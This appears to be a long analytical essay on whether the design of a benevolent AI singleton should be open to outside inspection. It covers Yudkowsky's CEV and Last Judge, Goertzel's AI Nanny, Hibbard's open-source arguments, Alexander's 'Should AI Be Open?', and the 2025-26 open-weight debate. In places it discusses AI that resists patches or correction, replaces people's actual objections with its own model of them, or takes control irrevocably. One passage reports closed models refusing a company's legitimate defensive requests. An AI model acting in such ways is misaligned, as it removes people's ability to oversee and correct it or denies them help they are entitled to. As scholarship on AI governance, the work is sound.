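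Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Yudkowsky says he might disagree with CEV because he missed something, because his own extrapolated wishes differ from humanity's, or because the extrapolation is wrong. Only the last is a malfunction, and someone who cannot see the reasoning would struggle to tell it from the others. Yudkowsky's measure of distance suggests a test: explain the extrapolated wish and see whether the person agrees. He accepts this test between people. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Fred's disagreement is final, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky does not hold an AI to the same rule, apparently because it could extrapolate more reliably and would lack the human urge to meddle, but Fred would have to take both claims on trust.

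Yudkowsky also discouraged public speculation about what CEV would do because he thought it distracted people from the technical work. On SL4, a mailing list where he discussed these ideas, people had to donate to the Singularity Institute before arguing about CEV's output, though they could point out problems for free. The price ranged from $10 for 48 hours to $1,000 for a pass that lasted until the Singularity, the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence.

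### The off switch and the Last Judge

Yudkowsky forbids the programmers to adjust a running CEV, because that would amount to taking over the world, but he lets them stop it. If a result appalled them, they could try another definition of what humanity wants, but only about three times, because a team that could look through many futures could pick the one it liked best. Eventually they would make a final decision to set the AI irrevocably in motion, and after that they would have no special role.

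Before that, a person called the Last Judge might look at the outcome. The programmers would appoint someone tolerant and broad-minded and show them the future the system had extrapolated. The judge would answer with a single bit, 1 to proceed or 0 to stop, because a judge who could request changes could shape the future to their own taste. Yudkowsky wasn't sure the theory would require a Last Judge, and he expected that setting one up safely would be hard.

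The judge, one person chosen by the project, would also have a hard task, because a good future might look dreadful. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have questioned ending slavery if it led to this. But the future could also be as bad as it looked. Yudkowsky concedes that a selfish 80 per cent of extrapolated humanity might vote to deprive the other 20 per cent of any say. He won't build in a bill of rights to prevent this, because if he wrote down ten rights, he would expect to get at least three wrong.

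Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, explains why letting nobody inspect the result might be tempting. If the ancient Greeks had built a CEV and inspected the result, they might have overruled it for containing too few glorious deaths in battle. If they had refused on principle to look, they might have missed a fault that turned their world into paperclips. One suggestion is to put the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that the programmers learn only the answer.

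Arbital also describes a check that needs no human judge:

1. The AI extrapolates the wishes of everyone on Earth.
2. It separately extrapolates the wishes of those who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions, and works out whether these idealized contributors would find the first result tolerable.
3. If they would not, it repeats the first step, leaving out any part of people's extrapolated minds that would ignore everyone else's wishes if it had the power.
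4. If the idealized contributors reject that result too, the AI shuts down.

The living contributors see neither result. The AI consults its own model of them, so a fault in how it extrapolates people could distort both the outcome and the verdict on it. The account does not raise this problem. The Last Judge would at least be a real person whose opinion the AI had not calculated.

### The AI Nanny

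Goertzel thought Yudkowsky's plans would require astounding breakthroughs in mathematics and science, and that dangerous technologies would probably arrive first. His AI Nanny would be a temporary measure, perhaps as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would protect people from one another and from their technology for about 200 years while they worked out how to create something better.

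To do this, it would need access to worldwide surveillance, and control of robots, factories, automated buildings and self-driving cars. Its makers would program it to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of basic goods, and to prevent any technology that threatened its work. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals or quickly raising its own intelligence. It would have to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within the 200 years.

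Goertzel argues from much the same worry as Bostrom's later vulnerable world hypothesis. He holds that nobody can stop technological progress, and that it gives small groups ever more destructive power while people become less able to monitor the danger. He adds that a permanent or very long ban on new technology would be undesirable, and that a Nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligence with a high chance of turning out well.

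According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon dispute that last claim, arguing that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of friendly AI. Goertzel answers a similar complaint by saying that the hardest part is keeping an AI's goals intact while it radically rewrites itself, which a Nanny would not do. But he admits that he has no perfect solution to the problem of specifying its goals precisely, or of changing them after a mistake. That unsolved problem could ruin the plan even if the Nanny never rewrites itself.

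He can imagine the most powerful governments installing the Nanny together, or one party installing it without asking anyone else. Critics asked whether the developers might secretly program the machine to obey only them. He replied that the developers would have a reason not to try, because anyone who suspected them might capture and torture them for the password. He added that an "open, international, democratic" development process would make a secret override less likely. This is the most direct argument for openness made for any of the designs, but he offers it as protection against dishonest developers and does not say what the Nanny would publish once it was running.

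One of the Nanny's inhibitions is that it should not do anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. The Nanny could obey this rule without telling people anything, because it could calculate whether they would object instead of asking them, as in CEV.

People who thought the Nanny had misunderstood its goals could tell it so, and it would be instructed to consider their suggestions with an open mind. Goertzel concedes that it might misinterpret that instruction as well. He recommends getting a feel for such a system before giving it too much power. He answers only "Oops" to the objection that someone might discover a fatal flaw just after the launch, when nobody could undo it.

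Even the time limit is uncertain. In *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, Goertzel (2012) suggests that people could launch the Nanny again if they had not solved the hard problems after 200 years, and he also considers a version designed to prevent the Singularity forever. People who had agreed to a temporary guardian would have good reason to ask which version was running. Goertzel calls the idea of an AI Nanny odious, as he does government, and invites readers to find something better.

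### Who outside the project could check

None of the three proposals uses the four kinds of openness set out earlier, but it is possible to sort them that way.

| | Sysop | CEV | AI Nanny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open design | Projects share safety research where trade secrets allow | A published aim, with no commitment to publish the code | Possibly, through an open development community |
| Open operation | People discover the limits by running into them | Perhaps a few learnable rules, but no reasons | Unspecified |
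| Open governance | None, and perhaps a secret launch | The programmers choose the starting process and the Last Judge | Perhaps an international, democratic process, perhaps one party acting alone |
| Shared control | People may move or stay, but not leave the Sysop's reach | The project may halt it before launch, and afterwards people's extrapolated wishes may change it | People may make suggestions, and the mandate runs out |

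Everyone who could inspect the system before launch would belong to the project or owe their position to it, except in Goertzel's open development process. After launch, the main remaining safeguard in CEV is that it should respond to people's objections. As Yudkowsky writes, "If we scream, the rules change." But the system would decide whether a protest expressed humanity's volition or a mistake like Fred's choice of box A.

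Publishing CEV's code would not be enough to let outsiders repeat the extrapolation. They would also need a comparable AI and the original system's models of human minds, which Yudkowsky says might draw on complete readouts of people's brains. Publishing models built from such readouts would expose everyone's private thoughts. None of the proposals addresses this conflict between letting outsiders check the system and protecting the privacy of the people it models.

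Outsiders can, however, check the written idea. In a note added in 2023, Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a serious flaw in one way of combining people's extrapolated wishes. Bostrom had proposed a model in which rival views bargain like delegates in a parliament, and if they fail to agree, a lottery makes one of them dictator. Suppose that one participant in 100 sincerely wants to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If a good future is worth 1 to the others, the lottery is worth

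0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to them. That is worse than having no future at all, so they would give the one malicious participant almost anything to avoid it. Yudkowsky agreed. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the flaw, potentially including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. The case shows that publication can expose an error the proposer missed, at least when the error is in an argument short enough to read.

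Publication also lets anyone dispute who should be included, though the programmers would make the final decision. CEV would extrapolate the volition of everyone now alive, including young children and uncontacted tribes, but leave out animals and the dead, partly because they cannot withdraw their political support. A commenter on the page objects that this is only one of many defensible rules. A rich person might want to weight people by their present influence, for instance, and someone with many children might want to include future generations.

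### What Yudkowsky and the other Extropians say now

Yudkowsky no longer presents CEV as a plan for the first superintelligence. Arbital calls it far too challenging for a first attempt and recommends starting with an AI that performs limited tasks. Rival groups could then agree in advance to try CEV next. They might agree more easily before anyone knew what the system would decide, which is another reason to keep its output hidden.

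On 9 January 2026 Yudkowsky debated the future of AI with Max More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, who had all been prominent on the Extropians list. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), he now regards friendly AI as a failed project because developers have turned to "black box" methods, which produce systems whose inner workings nobody can inspect. He expects a superintelligence built that way to cause human extinction.

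Goertzel expected the first advanced AI to have explicit goals and thought such a system would be fairly easy to turn into an AI Nanny. He warned that this might be harder if the system's designers only weakly understood how it represented the world. Today's large language models are closer to this second case. The makers of such a system could publish a list of its goals, but outsiders could not simply look inside to check whether it had them.

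The Mindplex account, written by an avowed supporter of advanced AI, replies that all sufficiently complex systems are partly black boxes, including people. That is a fair point about working with AI, but it is less reassuring about a singleton, because people rarely need to trust another person with power that nobody can take back. Other participants thought that future AI might be a "white box" that reasons transparently, or that several imperfect layers of protection might be enough.

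The Human+ AI Project, which organised the debate, argues instead that metaphors such as the black box ignore the feedback, oversight and adaptive design that shape real systems. Feedback and oversight make ordinary AI systems safer, but they depend on people being able to correct a system after its release. People would largely give up that power to a Sysop, a CEV or a Nanny. The project has announced a further discussion that will include Goertzel.

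To prevent disaster, Yudkowsky now proposes a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb the data centres of any country that defied a ban on superintelligence. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary of the debate, More objected that the control needed to stop AI everywhere would itself threaten human freedom.

The same summary reports that Yudkowsky would not trust today's developers to align AI even if their systems were fully transparent. He compared studying an AI's internals to playing a game against an alien whose mind you can read, but who is smarter than you and still getting smarter. He had more hope for enhancing human intelligence, because many humans start out friendly and it is easier to tell whether they have stayed that way. If he is right about the developers, transparency would help only if someone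 more competent had the power to act on what it showed.

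## The demand that such a system be open source

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued from 2003 that the public must have power over any superintelligent AI, and from 2008 that the public must also be able to see the AI's design. He was responding to the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, and was much more suspicious than the Institute of whoever would end up in charge.

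### From regulation to open source

Yudkowsky had written that AI didn't need government regulation because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to make an AI friendly. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, replied that the most powerful AIs would run on computers costing $5 billion, not $5,000, and that the corporations and governments that owned them would set their goals, rather than the researchers. Corporations would choose profit, and governments political and military power. He also complained that the institute's guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without rigorous standards, so wealthy owners could define them to suit themselves.

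Hibbard wanted a public movement strong enough to make governments regulate AI. When Yudkowsky challenged him to name one enforceable rule that would help, he drafted one in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003). The rule would require any machine that could learn and could perform at least a set number of operations per second (perhaps 10¹⁵) to start with human happiness as its only goal. In the strict version, only a government project like the Manhattan Project could build such machines. In a looser version, the government would also license private projects and put inspectors on their design teams. The designers would have to convince the inspectors that they were complying.

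This was a demand for shared control, exercised through elections. Neither version required anyone to publish a design. The strict version would also give one project a legal monopoly, which on a world scale would be close to a singleton.

Hibbard's later criticisms focused more on disclosure. The institute planned to prove mathematically that its AI would never change its main goal, but Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, pointed out that the institute had published no details. In May 2006, in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he asked whether the institute intended to build AI first and take over the world before governments had time to react and, if not, how anyone would enforce its design except through government.

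Anyone who plans a benevolent singleton has to explain how its design will be imposed on other developers. If governments won't do it, the singleton's makers must build it first and impose the design themselves. Everyone else will then depend on a design they may never have seen.

### Three arguments for publishing the design

Hibbard made his full case in *Open Source AI*, a short paper for a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind. One argument concerns corruption:

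1. The designers of superhuman AI, and the leaders who control the money for it, will make decisions that profoundly affect everyone. Whether they like it or not, they represent the interests of all humanity.
2. People who act as agents for others may serve themselves instead, and here the stakes make the temptation intense.
3. An essential tool against corruption is transparency, which lets people know the decisions and circumstances of those who represent them.
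4. Preventing corruption therefore requires transparency, including an open source design.

The three premises are about people and how they use their position, and design comes up only in the conclusion. To reach that conclusion, Hibbard needs a further premise, that agents can hide a self-serving decision inside the design. Otherwise it might be enough to publish the agents' contracts, finances and meeting minutes.

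The claim that designers are humanity's agents is also disputable, because an agent normally acts for someone who appointed them, and nobody appointed the designers. Hibbard accepts that law and public opinion don't yet treat designers as agents, and wants both to change. The claim would be hard to defend for ordinary inventors, since the inventors of the car affected every pedestrian without representing any of them. It is much more plausible for the makers of a singleton, who would be deciding how everyone is governed.

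Another of Hibbard's arguments is about mistakes and doesn't depend on anyone's bad faith. Shane Legg, an AI researcher, had argued that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky answered that he wanted to prove only that its intentions would stay friendly. Hibbard sided with Legg, because an AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world. But he argued that the design should be open whoever was right:

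- If no proof is possible, the next best safeguard is for as many intelligent people as possible to search the design for flaws.
- If a proof is possible, it may still contain errors, which open publication is the best way to find. Outsiders would also need the design to confirm that it meets the conditions of the proof.

These premises are entirely about design, and they apply even to a project run by morally perfect people. Proof-checking software can now catch errors in the steps of a formal proof, which weakens part of the second case. People would still have to judge whether they could accept the proof's definition of friendliness.

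Hibbard's own proposal went through something like this search for errors. He had suggested that an AI could learn to recognize happiness from people's faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected that such a system might fill the universe with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would surely be able to tell people from drawings. Publication had revealed a possible flaw, but the two men could not agree on whether it was real, and neither had the authority to settle the question.

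Hibbard's remaining argument is political. He thought that only politics could make the law recognize what designers owe to everyone else, and that the debate would be fierce because so much is at stake. An open design would set a cooperative tone by reassuring the public that they, and experts they trust, had a part in the decision. In this argument, openness matters mainly as a sign of how the designers treat other people, and it can mislead. In the Australian voting case, the public could read the code but had no say when the government removed the paper record.

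As evidence, Hibbard describes his experience with Vis5D, a 3D visualization program he released as open source in 1989. Its community was generous and helpful, and its mailing list never had a flame war, whereas users of a proprietary system in his own department distrusted one another. He calls this evidence anecdotal. It also comes from an easy case, because users of a visualization program aren't competing for control of the world.

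The paper's most original argument compares superhuman AI with weapons. Hibbard grants that humanity has arguably benefited from secrecy about nuclear and biological weapons. But the elites who hold those secrets would lose by using the weapons, since they would destroy productive capacity and their own legitimacy. An elite with a superhuman AI could grow stronger by using it selfishly, and could also use it to stop anyone else from building one. A singleton can by definition prevent rivals, so on this reasoning secrecy is hardest to justify for a singleton. Hibbard admits that malicious or incompetent people might build harmful AIs from an open design, but expects better people to outcompete them.

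### What Volkswagen hid, and how anyone knows Dr. Good

In 2016, Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues used *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* to launch a petition for transparency about "what AI is used for and how it works". Computer scientists everywhere can look for vulnerabilities and propose fixes if they know how AI works. People who know what it is used for can notice when a company or political campaign is using it to persuade them, and can press for treaties against military uses. The article also argued that AI should be something the whole human race does for itself, rather than something small groups foist on everyone else.

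In *Getting the word out about the petition* (2016), a thread on the petition's mailing list, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna supported transparency about both how AI is used and how it works. She wanted to separate these two requests from open source because she thought releasing the code of advanced AI would be dangerous. Hibbard replied the next day with *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which used the example of Volkswagen to show why he thought transparency and open source belonged together.

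Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognized an official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only while the test lasted. Hibbard argued that trade secrecy let the company say the software did one thing when it did another. This supplies the premise missing from his 2008 argument, that a developer can announce one purpose and build in another. A statement about what a system is for may therefore be worth little unless someone can compare it with the design.

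The Volkswagen example has limits. Investigators first noticed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road, without reading any code, which is closer to open operation than to open design. A singleton's subjects might have no comparable way to test its behavior, and they could not simply read a hidden purpose in an AI's weights the way an engineer could find Volkswagen's trick in its code.

Hibbard was also responding to an essay called *Should AI Be Open?*, which contrasted a "Dr. Good" with a "Dr. Evil" and a "Dr. Amoral". By its reasoning, it is safer for Dr. Good to develop AI privately than for everyone to have the plans. Hibbard asked how anyone knows that Dr. Good is good. He would let the Dr. Goods have glory and riches if the world got transparent AI. He wanted public opinion to make the best developers unwilling to work on secret projects.

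This is a strong reply to anyone who asks for supreme authority on the basis of their own good intentions. The argument for secrecy assumes that the right people have the AI, but secrecy removes much of the evidence that would show whether they do. Dr. Good might also start out sincere and change later.

It doesn't follow that everyone must be able to read the code. In a 2016 message to a petition supporter, Hibbard himself speculated that transparency might take the form of monitoring or inspection, as it does for weapons and financial institutions, depending on how much computing power a project used. Inspectors could find out whether Dr. Good was benevolent. Everyone else would have to trust the inspectors, which is an improvement only if the inspectors don't depend on Dr. Good.

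*The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017) applies the same reasoning to 23 principles for AI that a conference had just published. Hibbard refused to sign them because they did not require developers to disclose the "purpose and means" of all advanced systems. Under the principles, AI should conform to human values and respect the processes on which a healthy society depends. But people disagree about what a healthy society is, so without transparency the public would have to trust technology elites to interpret the words reasonably. Hibbard had made much the same complaint in 2003 about "good" and "valid", and it applies equally to "benevolent".

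He argued that publication would give bad actors little help, quoting Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, as saying that data, not algorithms, keep competitors out. But if data matter most, publishing only the algorithms would also give the public little, which weakens his own case for openness.

### Goertzel's case against closed groups

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, distrust self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". This goes further than Hibbard's worry about corruption, because an incorruptible group can still be wrong. They cite Linus's law, the programmers' maxim that with enough eyeballs all bugs are shallow. They add that outsiders can discuss the theory behind a friendly design in general terms, but can find the design's specific flaws only if they can see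 it.

They also doubt that closed groups will stay closed or in control. Someone may subvert the leadership, an outside power may use force, or a member may defect for money, power or spite. Hibbard similarly predicted in 2005 that the US government would take over the Singularity Institute's project if it succeeded. He compared the Institute's position with that of George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who applied to patent an encryption device in 1977 and, by Hibbard's account, faced prison if he continued or publicized the work. A defender of secrecy therefore has to show both that Dr. Good is benevolent and that Dr. Good will keep control of the AI.

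Goertzel and Pitt acknowledge that they rely on intuition. They recognize that terrorists might adapt an open project. But they observe that such groups have so far made little use of dangerous knowledge that is already public, apparently because few of their members have the skills. Nobody can say how far that protection extends. They conclude that neither approach is a panacea.

The paper also revises CEV in a way that makes some openness necessary. Goertzel's "coherent blended volition" would combine the essential elements of people's differing views into a harmonious whole. For the blend to be broadly acceptable, the parties must agree, to some extent, that it includes enough of what matters to them, which Yudkowsky's version does not require. They could hardly agree on this without seeing the blend.

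After the 2016 petition, many commenters objected that it would be dangerous to hand AGI to bad people. Goertzel (2016), in *Transparent AGI*, conceded that any particular system might be safer with a well-chosen group. But he argued that openness would also affect what developers built, so the choice isn't between closed and open versions of the same system. He expected an open project to produce a more robust and beneficial AGI, since it would draw on more kinds of people and wouldn't have a particular company's goals. He therefore compared three risks: a nasty group getting the AGI, a well-meaning group making a mess of it, and a group with narrow commercial or military aims making a mess of it.

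Suppose, for illustration, that with closed development the chances of disaster by these routes are 2, 5 and 20 per cent, and that openness changes them to 10, 3 and 8. If only one disaster can come first, the chances add up to 27 per cent for closed development and 21 per cent for open. Openness is then safer overall, even though it makes disaster caused by a nasty group five times as likely. But if the 10 were 17, the open total would be 28 per cent and closed development would be safer. Goertzel gives no figures. He says he has no knockout argument for openness, and that the apparent knockout argument against it is an illusion.

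He also says the answer might depend on how AGI is achieved. If it needs one simple trick that gives whoever knows it a dramatic advantage, there is a reasonable argument for keeping the trick secret, provided one trusts the people who know it. If it emerges from many different components over years of work, the secrets will probably leak anyway, and a large and varied community can do more to improve the components. Modern AI models don't fit either case neatly, because they have developed gradually but training the largest ones takes computing resources that a community of volunteers doesn't have.

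### Secrecy as evidence of bad intent

Around 2010, some people arguing online about the Singularity Institute not only questioned whether a secret project could be trusted but treated secrecy itself as a bad sign. One commenter reasoned that well-meaning developers want to cooperate, so they need a way to recognize one another. A signal of good intentions is credible only if it requires a sacrifice, such as giving away valuable code. The commenter concluded that developers who refuse to share show themselves to be selfish and lose the help of those who do share. When someone else defended the institute by saying it had given sincere private assurances, a critic answered that the traditional way to show you wouldn't run off with the results was to release open source code under a permissive licence.

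Secrecy is weaker evidence of bad aims when well-meaning developers often keep secrets too. Suppose half of all projects have bad aims, and 90 per cent of those are secretive. If only 10 per cent of well-meaning projects are secretive, learning that a project is secretive raises the probability that its aims are bad from 50 to 90 per cent. If 60 per cent of well-meaning projects keep secrets because they fear theft or misuse, the probability rises only to 60 per cent. Yudkowsky's fear of causing a panic is another unselfish motive for secrecy.

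An opponent of this view in the same discussions argued that open source projects behave better because abusive organizations don't publish their code in the first place, not because publication restrains anyone. This is a good objection to relying on openness as a safeguard, but it strengthens the case for openness as a signal. If abusive organizations do avoid publishing, a decision to publish is evidence about the people who made it.

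A defender of openness replied that publication does restrain developers, because users can copy the code and develop it independently. When volunteers working on OpenOffice, a free office program, feared what its new owner, Oracle, might do with it, they started their own version, LibreOffice. No such rival could survive under a singleton, so this restraint would disappear when people most needed it.

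The signal can also stop being valid if the developer stops publishing. The petition praised the newly founded OpenAI for its initial orientation toward open source, but Goertzel noted on his website that it had made no long-term commitment to openness. In the mailing list thread, Krakovna quoted one of OpenAI's researchers as saying that the company had no obligation to share everything and that its name was in that sense a misnomer. Customers of a company that stops publishing still have the old code and other suppliers, but if a singleton stopped publishing after it took power, people would still have to obey it and would have only an old description of how it worked.

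### Opening a singleton, or preventing one

So far, the demand has mostly been that whoever builds a very powerful AI should let others see inside it. Some people instead want open source tools in order to stop any singleton from forming.

In *The importance of open-source cryptography for Singleton prevention*, LessWrong user snarles argued that a group that developed AGI well ahead of its competitors might gain an economic or even a political monopoly. If researchers shared their work, or hackers and insiders leaked it, the race would stay close and many powers would have AGI at about the same time. Even then, whoever had the most computing power might pull ahead. Snarles thought the greatest danger was a secret breakthrough in codebreaking, which would let one power read everyone else's messages while protecting its own, and proposed keeping all cryptography research public, including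 the mathematics behind it.

A commenter explained how openness could make a dangerous technique safer. Some widely used encryption depends on the difficulty of splitting very large numbers into their prime factors. Someone who found a fast method and kept it secret could do great damage. If everyone knew about the method, they would know to stop relying on that encryption, and the method would soon have fewer codes to break. The same is not true of weapons, which still work after they are published.

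Other readers found the plan weak. A cryptography specialist repeatedly asked what new capability would be harmful only if it stayed secret, and gave up without understanding the answer. Others pointed out that a superintelligence could use robots to seize the machines at either end of a conversation, and that a group could still form a singleton by taking everyone else's research and withholding its own. One noted that several AIs with different goals might cooperate with one another and ignore humans.

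Snarles first wrote that most readers would consider a singleton undesirable. One reply called a friendly AI singleton the only outcome likely to be worthwhile, and another said that most readers preferred a singleton. Snarles then edited the post to exempt friendly AI. The edit changes the proposal more than it might seem to, because researchers can't restrict a published mathematical result to use against bad singletons, so open research that keeps a tyrant from pulling ahead would also hold back a friendly AI.

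People who want a benevolent singleton to be open accept that one system will rule and ask to see how it works. Their demand can therefore conflict with the demand to spread the technology, whose supporters hope no such system will ever exist. Asking for full open source rights tends to amount to the second demand, since those rights allow anyone to build a competitor.

Hibbard belongs mainly with those who want such a system to be open to inspection. In 2016 he expected a few large AIs to shape the world, because intelligence would earn money and money would buy more intelligence. He wanted public oversight of those AIs. Goertzel is harder to classify, because his AI Nanny would be a central authority with an open development process, but in his 2016 reply to critics he favoured an AGI that nobody owns.

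### Who asks for openness in 2025 and 2026

Recent demands for open AI mostly come from people who want power spread out. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), Ben Brooks argues that the most capable models should be open source. He warns of "digital feudalism" in which users can't meaningfully inspect, adapt or control the services they depend on.

In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that the company would have to be careful about what it released because of the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). By August 2026 he was warning that the biggest risk was one entity with too much control (Axios, 2026, *Zuckerberg*), and Meta was again releasing model weights. ICTbusiness' *Meta CEO says superintelligence is essential for global economy* describes his aim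 as a balance of power, with "personal superintelligence" in the hands of individuals instead of a few companies or governments.

Zuckerberg also promised a private mode in which not even Meta could see what people told their AI agents. Hibbard wanted everyone to know what powerful AI systems were being used for. The two aims are compatible if individuals keep their privacy and large organizations disclose how they use AI, but a world of private agents would be harder to oversee.

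Meta's first release under the new policy was Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. People can control such a model, but it doesn't put them on equal terms with the owner of a data centre. Snarles had noted that even if everyone has the technology, whoever has the most computing power may still pull ahead.

Commercial interests favour openness too. In a letter supporting open weights, Microsoft (2026) argues that competition prevents the gains from AI from going to only a few, and that business customers don't want to depend on a single provider. *Mark Zuckerberg warns against AI power concentration* notes that American companies also face pressure from Chinese open models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. These motives don't make the arguments wrong, but they can change with the market, as Meta's policy did within about a year.

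Other publications call for more than open weights. The full title of Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) calls for "truly open source" models for science and society. United Nations University's *Open source AI and the choice before us* presents the issue as one of power and of who controls the assumptions built into AI systems. Linux Foundation's *Collective Wisdom* calls for open debate about how to measure AI's success and for broad auditing of the systems. These last two are closest to Hibbard because they address who decides what AI is for, but they discuss AI in general, not a supreme authority.

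An opinion piece on the cryptocurrency site CryptoSlate explicitly rejects that possibility. It calls for many AIs that argue and negotiate like a parliament, "not a singular god-entity", and for limits on their openness.

Zuckerberg, Microsoft and the CryptoSlate author argue for many systems, not for the right to inspect a single ruling one. If they succeed, nobody will need that right. But distributing today's models doesn't entitle anyone to inspect a later system that gets far ahead, and Hibbard expected the leaders' advantage to grow.

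## The case against publishing the design

The earliest objection to open-sourcing an AI was about practicality, not danger. In July 2001 someone asked why the Singularity Institute had no project on SourceForge, a site where volunteers wrote software together. Yudkowsky answered that he had once planned to build an AI that way, but changed his mind after reading Eric S. Raymond, a programmer known for his essays on open source. He now thought that open source works best when people already understand what they are building, as the makers of Linux did because earlier versions of Unix existed. Volunteers also tend to stay away until some running code does something impressive, and an AI might need an enormous amount of code before it did anything. He expected the work to need a tightly knit team, especially at first, but was still willing to open-source some of the tools.

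All of this counts against developing an AI in public, but not against publishing one that a small team has finished, as companies do today when they train a model in-house and release its weights. The later objection is harder to answer because it concerns what readers might do with the design.

### Readers who can run what they read

In *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines people in the 1920s who fear that one country will monopolize atomic weapons. Their physicists invent a bomb that anyone can build from Model T engine parts, but that blows up a hemisphere if the builder makes a mistake. They send instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed. Alexander was responding to the founders of OpenAI, who had just promised to make their work available to everyone.

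In Alexander's essay, Dr. Good discovers how to build a superintelligence and publishes the design, but delays launching it so that she can test it. Her rival, Dr. Amoral, isn't malicious, but he wants to finish first and doesn't worry about losing control of his AI. He downloads the plans and switches the machine on. Publishing the design therefore lets the most careless person in the world decide when a superintelligence is launched. Suppose that each group with the design has a 5 per cent chance of launching it too soon. If 20 groups have it and decide independently, the chance that at least one launches too soon is 64 per cent.

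Alexander says his argument depends on two assumptions. The first is a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from far below human ability to far above it very quickly. He points out that evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands to get from there to nuclear weapons. The second is that AI is difficult to control. Google can patch Google Maps when it directs someone off a cliff, but a system more powerful than its makers might resist the patch. He thinks that if takeoff were slow and control easy, publishing the design would have the real benefit of preventing anyone from gaining too much power by owning the only AI.

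Willison (2024) reproduces a 2016 email in which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever reasons the same way. He argued that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware build unsafe AI. He therefore expected OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. He took the "Open" in its name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it exists, which he thought didn't require sharing the science.

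Alexander also argues that the benefit of openness is small, because governments break up companies that grow too powerful and even a world run by Google would be nowhere near as bad as human extinction. This argument works poorly for a singleton, because no government could break it up, and a cruel singleton might last as long as civilization does. Since both publishing the design and keeping it secret could lead to catastrophe, the comparison depends on how likely each catastrophe is, and Alexander gives no estimate.

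In his 2016 reply to the essay, Hibbard rejected the hard takeoff. He expected the first human-level AI to need computing resources that only a few institutions had, and to use them fairly efficiently already, so neither the resources nor the efficiency could suddenly multiply. He also argued that intelligence requires knowledge, which takes time to gather from the world. Finally, he pointed to mammal brains, which differ 10,000-fold in volume but all have a "network diameter", a measure of how many connections separate one neuron from another, of about 2.6. Larger brains keep this number constant by giving each neuron more connections, so if AI works like a brain, making it bigger becomes steadily harder.

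Hibbard also thought that projects on this scale would be hard to hide. Dr. Amoral might have the plans, but governments could find and stop him if the public demanded it, and AI would help them search. For this to work everywhere, governments would need much of the power that defenders of a singleton want to create for detecting and suppressing rivals. They would also have to use it against their own secret projects.

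His point about resources is a better defence of publishing code than of publishing weights, because someone who has the weights doesn't have to pay to train the model. A Mozilla report, described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, puts the weights of the Chinese model Kimi K3 at about 1.56 terabytes and suggests running it on 64 or more specialized chips, so most people who download the model can't run it. But plenty of companies could, and smaller models fit on one chip. A government watching for huge new data centres could easily miss systems this small.

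The British government's AI Security Institute calls the danger from released weights "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Users can strip out a model's safeguards, copy it freely and run it where nobody can supervise them. The institute also lists benefits, including that no provider can change or shut down a model people run themselves.

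Safeguards can block defenders as well as attackers. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, recounts that when attackers targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it sought help from closed frontier models. Their safeguards blocked the requests, so it defended itself with an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. This is a good argument for openness where defenders can respond in time, but it doesn't help against Dr. Amoral's machine if a single launch is enough to end the contest.

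### What Bostrom would publish

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) considers several things a project could publish and judges them differently.

| What a project publishes | Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|
| Source code and scientific findings | Good in the near term, but likely to tighten the race as advanced AI approaches |
| Data | Much the same as code, with added privacy problems |
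| Safety techniques | Good, provided that little else leaks out with them |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed, because society can prepare but rivals may race harder |
| Goals, plans and governance | Generally welcome |

In the short term, publishing code spreads useful techniques at almost no cost. The medium-term effect is less certain, because companies may invest less in ideas they can't monopolize, but researchers also waste less effort duplicating one another's work or negotiating over patents. Bostrom's best guess is that a laboratory does some good and slightly speeds up progress by being more open about basic research.

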